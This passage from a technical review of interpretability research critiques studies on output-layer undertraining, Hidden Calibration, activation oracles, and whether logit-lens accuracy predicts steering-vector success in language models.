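For Pythia-6.9B at step 512, even the best of the intermediate output matrices left the choice between verbs at chance. This is a strong negative result, because picking the best matrix after seeing all the scores should make success more likely. An untrained output layer is therefore not enough to explain the failure. The hidden states separated singular from plural subjects, but along a direction that none of these output layers used for the two verbs. For the model to choose the right verb, the hidden states had to change, either alone or together with the output layer.

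Swapping in the final unembedding matrix did help in a smaller model at a later step, raising Pythia-1B's accuracy on verbs at step 1,000 from 0.800 to 0.925. After a rotation meant to remove differences in coordinates, however, accuracy was only 0.566. If the step-1,000 and final matrices had differed only by a rotation, the rotated version would have reproduced the original 0.800.

The fall below that level shows that the rotation also removed something useful. A rotation fitted to more than 50,000 output vectors can bring most of them closer to their earlier positions while turning the vectors for a few verbs the wrong way. So we can't safely conclude either that the improvement was an artefact or that the final matrix contained a better arrangement of verbs that would work in any orientation.

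The paper also broke the final output vectors into a set of shared directions, each used by only some tokens. Eight of these directions accounted for most of the distinction between the verbs. Removing them lowered accuracy on the step-1,000 states from 0.900 to 0.487, and keeping only those eight gave 0.938. Removing eight comparable random directions instead gave 0.931. A very small part of the output layer can therefore determine whether a model appears to have learned a grammatical rule.

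### Speeding up the output layer

To test whether the output layer's learning speed affects the gap, *Learning to Read Out* trained 31-million-parameter models from the same starting weights on the same data. Three runs differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix, which was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the usual value.

A higher learning rate for the output layer made the output vectors develop earlier. The typical direction was strongest at step 128 in the slowest run, step 64 in the normal one and step 32 in the fastest. Higher rates also reduced the early advantage of probes on the hidden states over the model's own predictions. In these runs, the advantage was in predicting how common the next word is, rather than its grammar. It disappeared by step 1,024 in the two faster runs and by step 2,048 in the slowest.

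Results from swapping unembedding matrices between checkpoints suggest the same cause. In the slowest run, prediction loss on the step-256 states was 0.91 nats lower with the matrix from step 512 than with their own matrix. This improvement remained after rotation. In the fastest run, every checkpoint's states had the lowest loss with their own matrix.

These runs give the clearest evidence of an undertrained output layer, though the intervention doesn't completely isolate that layer. Gradients reach the hidden layers through the unembedding matrix, so changing how fast that matrix learns also changes the hidden states. The experiment had one run per setting. The matrix contained about 42 per cent of each model's parameters, compared with about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B, so the effect could be smaller in large models.

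The faster output layer gave no lasting advantage. Early in training, the fastest run's loss was 1.20 nats below the normal run's, but the final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. This general undertraining is therefore unlikely to explain failures in a finished model. A finished model could still have vectors that are undertrained for rare uses of a token, which is essentially what Garcia proposes for digits.

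### Replacing label words with class means

In finished models, one can avoid using the label words' output vectors. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* does this with Hidden Calibration, the nearest-mean rule described earlier.

For two classes, this amounts to a linear readout. Expanding the squared distances shows that the method chooses "positive" when

$$(\mu_+ - \mu_-) \cdot h > \frac{\lVert\mu_+\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_-\rVert^2}{2}.$$

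It therefore replaces the label-difference direction with the class gap and puts the threshold halfway between the class means. The earlier comparison of filters and patterns showed that the class gap isn't generally the best direction, so a better classifier might reveal an even larger gap between the probe and the output layer.

The experiments tested Hidden Calibration on models with 1.6 to 34 billion parameters, including GPT2-XL, OPT-2.7B and several Llama models. Hidden Calibration and the competing methods each used 16 labelled prompts per class. Hidden Calibration's macro F1 was about 20 per cent higher than that of the strongest competing method, and up to about 100 per cent higher than that of the unadjusted label probabilities. Macro F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the classes.

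The baselines that used label words chose only among those words, so competition from other tokens can't account for the gains. A comparison with earlier calibration methods also makes an offset an incomplete explanation. These methods multiply each label's probability by a positive number $A$ and add a constant $B$. With two labels, let $d$ be the logit difference and $\sigma(d)$ the probability of "positive". The calibrated choice is "positive" when

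$$A_+\sigma(d) + B_+ > A_-\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big) + B_-.$$

As $d$ increases, the left side rises and the right side falls, so the rule is a threshold on $d$. With two labels, none of the methods can change the direction. The paper describes some of them as rotating the boundary, but rotating it would require multiplying the logits rather than the probabilities.

Poorly estimated thresholds could still account for some of Hidden Calibration's advantage. To test the directions apart from the thresholds, the researchers projected the states onto each method's direction and measured how much the classes overlapped. For two equally common classes, no rule based on the projection can have an error rate below half the overlapping area. The overlap was consistently larger for the label-word directions than for the class gaps. The label-word directions were therefore poor readout directions in these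 models, even with an ideal threshold.

In OPT-2.7B, adding examples to the prompt reduced the overlap along the class gaps, while the overlap along the label-word directions stayed high. This is at odds with the later results of Yang and colleagues, whose directional measures improved with more examples in Llama and Gemma models. The findings could both be correct, because OPT-2.7B is older and smaller than most of those models and overlap isn't one of Yang and colleagues' measures. Measuring overlap in the later models would help explain the difference.

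### When an oracle can't name a secret word

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Researchers can ask an oracle in plain English what a model is representing, but the answer depends on the oracle's own output layer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that an oracle can become worse at naming a concept after training on a model that constantly represents that concept.

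They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a game in which the model keeps a secret word and may give hints without saying it. The secret words were "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". They then trained one oracle on the original model's hidden states and others on the game-playing models' hidden states. Each oracle received hidden states from layer 18 and the question "What is the secret word in this text?"

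For models trained only on the game and that would give hints, the oracle trained on the original model produced the right word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret did so 71 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a model with the same secret did so only 35 per cent of the time, though one might have expected them to do better.

The oracles' own hidden states still predicted the secret. When the states came from models giving hints, probes at layer 33 were at least 93 per cent accurate for every oracle at identifying which of the five words was involved. A logit lens at the same layer ranked the right word much lower in the oracles trained on that word.

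| Secret word | Rank in the original oracle | Rank in the oracle trained on the same word | Ranks in oracles trained on other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 1 | 97 | 1 to 34 |
| flag | 1 | 247 | 1 to 13 |
| leaf | 3 | 8,788 | 15 to 367 |
| moon | 1 | 267 | 1 to 29 |
| wave | 2 | 252 | 7 to 48 |

The table shows a selective failure, but the comparison with the probe isn't quite fair. The probe chose among five words, while the rank is a position in a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. "Leaf" could rank 8,788th and still beat the other four words. Restricting the readout to the same five words would show whether the oracle confused the secrets or merely stopped giving them as answers.

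The probe may also have used something other than the secret. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that their probes on the game-playing models had examples from the same fine-tuned models in both the training and test data, so the probes could have learned to identify a particular model instead of its word. The same concern applies to the probes on the oracles, which used just two game-playing models per word. These probes also averaged states over the oracle's whole answer, so an oracle that consistently said "tree" instead of "leaf" would give the probe an easy clue. Oracles trained on the same secret gave the exact word 35 per cent of the time, and either the exact word or a close associate 51 per cent of the time. A probe on the state just before the guess, tested on a game-playing model left out of its training data, would be more convincing.

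Interventions suggest that the problem arises before the output layer. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 restored the most probability to the secret word, while removing it from the final layers had no consistent effect. In another test, the game-playing model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the opposite.

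The oracle may have learned an offset that lowers the logit of "leaf" whatever hidden states it receives. The results would also fit a change in direction that makes the oracle's state for "leaf" point away from the word's output vector only when the secret is "leaf". Comparing the logit of "leaf" across game-playing models with different secrets could distinguish these explanations. If the logit is low for all of them but still highest when the secret is "leaf", the oracle has an offset, and adding a constant to that logit should restore the answer. If the secret no longer affects the logit, adding a constant won't restore the answer.

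## Whether the measures predict the effect of steering

Steering changes a model's output by adding a vector to its hidden states while it runs. Researchers often build the vector by averaging the states for each of two sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Two studies from 2026 tested whether logit-lens accuracy on the unsteered states predicts which concepts can be steered and at which layers, and they came to nearly opposite conclusions. One reason is that the first study steered the model towards the same answer on every prompt, while the second needed a different answer for each prompt.

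### Steering towards a single answer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measured full-vocabulary logit-lens accuracy at each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. The prompts covered arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word transformations such as plurals, and analogies. For each group, Billa chose a target answer, such as "Spanish" for geography. The steering vector was the average hidden state for prompts with that answer minus the average for the others. Billa added it to the other prompts' hidden states and recorded how much the target's probability rose.

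Logit-lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 and climbed steeply between layers 18 and 24. The steering effect rose at similar depths, and its Spearman correlation with accuracy across layers was between 0.72 and 0.87 for the five groups. Part of this correlation arises because both quantities grow with depth. With depth held constant, the pooled correlation was 0.51, and the correlation for geography was no longer statistically significant.

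Billa compared concepts by writing prompts with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and testing up to 24 such pairs of answers on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The correlation between a concept's peak logit-lens accuracy and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Many concepts scored close to zero on both measures. Among those with an accuracy above 10 per cent, the correlation was only about 0.5 for Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but 0.84 to 0.93 for the other three models.

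Billa's measure of success also favours a high correlation. If the other logits stay the same, adding 2 to a token's logit raises a probability of 0.1 per cent to 0.7 per cent, but a probability of 20 per cent to 65 per cent. The same increase in the logit therefore looks much more effective when the answer already ranks high, which is also when logit-lens accuracy tends to be high. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by scoring steering with the logit difference between two answers.

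The accuracies are also hard to interpret. On Gemma-2-2B, none of the two-answer concepts exceeded 49.5 per cent, which a layer could reach by always giving the same answer. High accuracy in this model may therefore only mean that the prompt makes one of the answer words likely. Always giving the same answer can't explain Llama-3.1-8B's 70 per cent on continents.

Accuracy on Gemma-2-2B predicted the effect of steering on Llama-3.1-8B almost as well as Llama's own accuracy did (a correlation of 0.88 compared with 0.91). Much of the correlation must therefore come from something the models share, such as how naturally a prompt leads to its answer, rather than from the geometry of a particular model.

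The clearest exception was whether a number is odd or even. Logit-lens accuracy peaked at 27 per cent on Gemma-2-2B, but steering raised the target's probability by less than one percentage point. When the steering vector was multiplied by the unembedding matrix, more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher than "odd", so the vector didn't point towards the word it was meant to promote. In the text, Billa lists gender as a second exception, with a rise of 1.2 points, but the table for the same model shows a rise of 15.1 points, the third-largest effect.

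### The probe gap

To find out whether an answer that the logit lens misses is absent or encoded in another form, Billa trained a small network $f$ to correct the hidden state before the output layer reads it. The probe gap is the resulting gain in accuracy:

$$\Delta_\ell = A\big(h_\ell + f(h_\ell)\big) - A(h_\ell),$$

where $A$ is full-vocabulary accuracy after the final normalisation. The network has one hidden layer of 512 units, and the unembedding matrix stays fixed.

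| Prompts | Model's own accuracy | Best logit-lens accuracy | With the trained network | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 78% | 71% | 95% | 24 points |
| Arithmetic | 66% | 69% | 90% | 22 points |
| Word transformations | 62% | 51% | 65% | 14 points |
| Analogies | 72% | 45% | 63% | 18 points |
| Geography | 60% | 28% | 100% | 72 points |

Billa expects ordinary steering to fail where the gap is large, because the concept is present but not aligned with the output vectors. No method should work where even the corrected accuracy is low. But the network outperforms the model on four of the five groups, so the network has probably learned part of the task. A control with shuffled answers would help show how much of the gap comes from the hidden states.

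The gap also explains less about the middle layers than Billa suggests. According to the main text, the trained network scores above 70 per cent for all five groups at layer 15, where the logit lens detects nothing and steering has no effect. But according to an appendix, the network doesn't pass 50 per cent until layer 19 for word transformations and layer 20 for analogies.

### Simpler ways to choose a layer

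The next table shows how many percentage points steering added to the target's probability on Gemma-2-2B under different rules for choosing the layer. Billa omitted the probe for two groups because they had only three or four prompts with the target answer.

| Prompts | Best layer, found by trying all | Highest logit-lens accuracy | Always the second-to-last layer | Highest probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
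| Sequences | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 0.4 |
| Word transformations | 24.4 | 24.3 | 24.3 | – |
| Analogies | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | – |
| Arithmetic | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| Geography | 8.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 3.4 |

The logit lens is clearly better for choosing where to steer than the probe or the common practice of using the middle layer, where the effect was almost zero. The probe was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, so its highest score is little help in choosing one. But always steering at the second-to-last layer works nearly as well as using the logit lens, and equally well on three groups. The logit-lens rule also excludes the final layer; otherwise it would choose that layer for geography and lose almost the whole effect.

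Billa also tried to turn answers about London into answers about Paris. On Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering worked at the recommended layer but had no effect at the middle layer.

Any rule based on average accuracy chooses the same layer for all prompts. *Where to Steer* (2026) constructs a four-input example in which the best layer alternates between the first layer and the second, and steering at the wrong one moves the output away from the target behaviour.

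### Steering towards a task

A function vector makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without worked examples in the prompt. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) calculated it as the difference between the average final-token state on 15 prompts with five worked examples each and the average on the same 15 prompts without examples. Yang and colleagues built their task vector from the outputs of induction heads, but used it for the same purpose.

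Adding a function vector just before the output layer would change a given token's logit by the same amount on every prompt, apart from the effect of normalisation, so it couldn't favour "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan. The vector's effect therefore depends on the prompt's content, and usually on later layers to combine the vector with that content.

Nadaf tested 12 tasks on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, with eight prompt templates per task. The best layer for adding the function vector was on average between a third and halfway through the model. For plurals on the base Llama model, the best layer averaged 8, but before layer 24 the right word appeared among the logit lens's top ten tokens on fewer than a tenth of prompts. So the middle of a model can be a good place to add a function vector, even though Billa found the middle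 useless for promoting a single answer.

Projecting the vectors through the unembedding matrix didn't reveal what they do. Even for vectors that steered with over 90 per cent accuracy, the top 50 tokens were mostly unrelated fragments. Billa's successful vectors, by contrast, often ranked the target word first. After accounting for the task, the cosine between function vectors from different templates explained at most a further 1.1 per cent of the variation in how well a vector worked on another template.

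### How often steering and decoding agreed

Nadaf counted steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10 per cent at the best layer and strength, and decoding as successful if, at some layer, the logit lens ranked the answer among its top ten tokens on more than 10 per cent of unsteered prompts. Nadaf reports averaging steering accuracy over templates, but the published counts match the best template. The right-hand column uses the averages from the paper's appendix.

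| Outcome for the 72 task and model combinations | Best template | Average over templates |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and decoding both succeed | 58 | 53 |
| Only steering succeeds | 10 | 9 |
| Only decoding succeeds | 3 | 8 |
| Neither succeeds | 1 | 2 |

Nadaf emphasises that steering without decoding was much more common than the reverse, but this depends on using the best template. When averages are used instead, the two kinds of disagreement are about equally common.

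The two methods agree on 59 combinations in the first column and 55 in the second. If they were unrelated but each succeeded just as often, they would agree on about 58 and 54. A pass or fail at 10 per cent on the logit lens is therefore almost useless for predicting whether steering will pass.

The full scores are more informative. Within each model, the Spearman correlation between logit-lens score and average steering accuracy is between 0.62 and 0.84. These correlations were calculated from Nadaf's tables without the sentiment task, which had a different decoding score. They fit Billa's conclusion better than Nadaf's. However, the models' accuracy without steering also correlated with steering accuracy, at 0.73 to 0.87. The logit-lens score may mostly identify tasks the model can already do, which are easier to find by running the model normally.

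### The cases that no decoder could read

Nadaf examined the ten cases of steering without decoding with two further decoders. The first was a tuned lens with a diagonal matrix. This check started from 14 cases instead of ten, and the lens resolved one. A diagonal matrix can stretch each coordinate but can't turn one direction into another, so the lens's failure on the other cases is only weak evidence about whether a full tuned lens would work. The second decoder, a two-layer network, recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. It was tested on inputs absent from its training data and compared with a control network trained on shuffled answers.

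Three of the remaining five are about the colours of objects. There were only about eight colours, so a decoder could put the right one in its top ten by listing them all. The network scored 82 to 88 per cent and its control 88 to 99 per cent, so a real signal would have been very hard to detect. On the base Gemma model, the logit lens read the colour on 73 per cent of prompts, yet the network still failed the test.

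The fourth case is synonyms on the instruction-tuned Mistral model, where the logit lens scored 9.1 per cent, just under the threshold. The network is a poor measure for such tasks because most test answers never occur in its training data. For past tenses and plurals on Gemma, the network scored zero, although the logit lens scored 67 to 90 per cent.

The last case is first letters on the base Llama model. The steering score is doubtful here because Nadaf accepted any continuation that contained the right letter, so the model could pass by repeating the word.

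On the base Llama model, steering at layer 4 gave the right capital for 88 per cent of countries with the best template, but the logit lens placed the capital in its top ten on at most 7.8 per cent of steered prompts at any later layer. A similar difference in scoring probably explains this gap. The later layers include the last, so if both figures refer to the same steering strength, the capital can't have been the first generated token on more than 7.8 per cent of prompts. But steering counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in five generated tokens, so the model may have named it a few tokens later. The logit lens score may also have used the wrong form of the word, for example one without a leading space.

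These five cases are therefore weak evidence that there are answers no decoder can find. The results for plurals and other tasks whose answers become readable at later layers are better evidence for the narrower claim that a vector can be effective at a layer where the output vectors reveal nothing about the answer.

### How later layers transform a direction

Suppose a hidden state is $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the coordinate along the label-difference direction, and a later layer adds $(-x + 2y,\ 0)$. The result is $(2y, y)$. Adding the vector $(0,1)$ before this layer doesn't change $x$, so the logit lens shows no effect on the choice of label, but the final $x$ rises by 2. Adding $(1,0)$ raises $x$ by 1 at first, but the later layer removes the change.

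For a small steering vector $v$, the final logit difference changes by approximately

$$(w_+ - w_-)^\top J v,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the remaining computation, including the final normalisation, for that prompt. The logit lens ignores the later layers' part of $J$, which matters least near the end of the model. This may be why Billa's successful layers were so late.

The same function vector has to push different prompts towards different answers, so its effect must depend on the prompt. Suppose the state is $(x, t, c)$, where a larger $x$ favours "Paris" over "Tokyo", $t$ is zero without steering, and $c$ is 1 for France and −1 for Japan. A later layer adds the product $tc$ to $x$. Steering by adding $(0,1,0)$ then raises $x$ by 1 for France and lowers it by 1 for Japan. If the two countries are equally common, the average effect of $t$ on $x$ is zero, so even the Jacobian lens,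 which averages over prompts, wouldn't detect it. Attention and gated layers can multiply quantities in this way. The information in $c$ may also be stored at the word "France" until an attention head copies it, and a decoder applied to the last token wouldn't find it there.

Liang and colleagues found a direction with a similar switching role in a small looped transformer that follows chains of relations. The hidden state for each relation changes after the model uses that relation. When they replaced an unused relation's state with the state it has after use, the model skipped the relation, even though it was still in the input, and accuracy on that step fell to 9.4 per cent. Adding one direction, estimated from other positions, restored accuracy to 93.8 per cent, while a random direction of the same length had no effect.

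Nadaf's cases where decoding works but steering fails don't show that later layers erase a readable answer. Most involve either spelling words backwards, where logit-lens scores are only slightly above the 10 per cent threshold, or sentiment, where decoding between two labels could easily pass it by chance. Steering may also have failed because the function vector was poor.

### Removing only the readable component

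A more direct experiment would remove the part of the hidden state that the logit lens uses and then let the model finish its computation. Let $\hat r$ be the unit vector along $w_+ - w_-$ with the final normalisation's gains folded in, and $\bar h$ the mean state at the chosen layer. Replace each state with

$$h' = h - \big(\hat r \cdot (h - \bar h)\big)\,\hat r,$$

so that all the states have the same component along $\hat r$. Then run the remaining layers and measure the final margin, the right label's logit minus the other label's.

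If removing the readable component makes the margin collapse, the model was relying on that component. If the margin hardly changes, the later layers either used other directions or positions to get the answer, or discarded the component. Adding a multiple of $\hat r$ to the original state helps distinguish these cases. A change in the final margin would show that the component still matters when present, while no change would suggest that later layers erase or override it. Removing an equally large component along random directions would control for general damage.

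Similarly, one can split a steering vector $v$ into a part along $\hat r$ and a part perpendicular to it, and add each separately. In the two-coordinate example, the vector $(1,1)$ raises the final $x$ by 2, and the whole effect comes from the perpendicular part. Billa and Nadaf added whole vectors, so their experiments don't separate the effects of the two parts.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a related test in which they removed the directions of intermediate words. The Jacobian lens's directions had the larger effect, which fits the idea that later layers transform their input. But each direction was for a single word, and they measured changes in the final answer instead of the margin between two labels.
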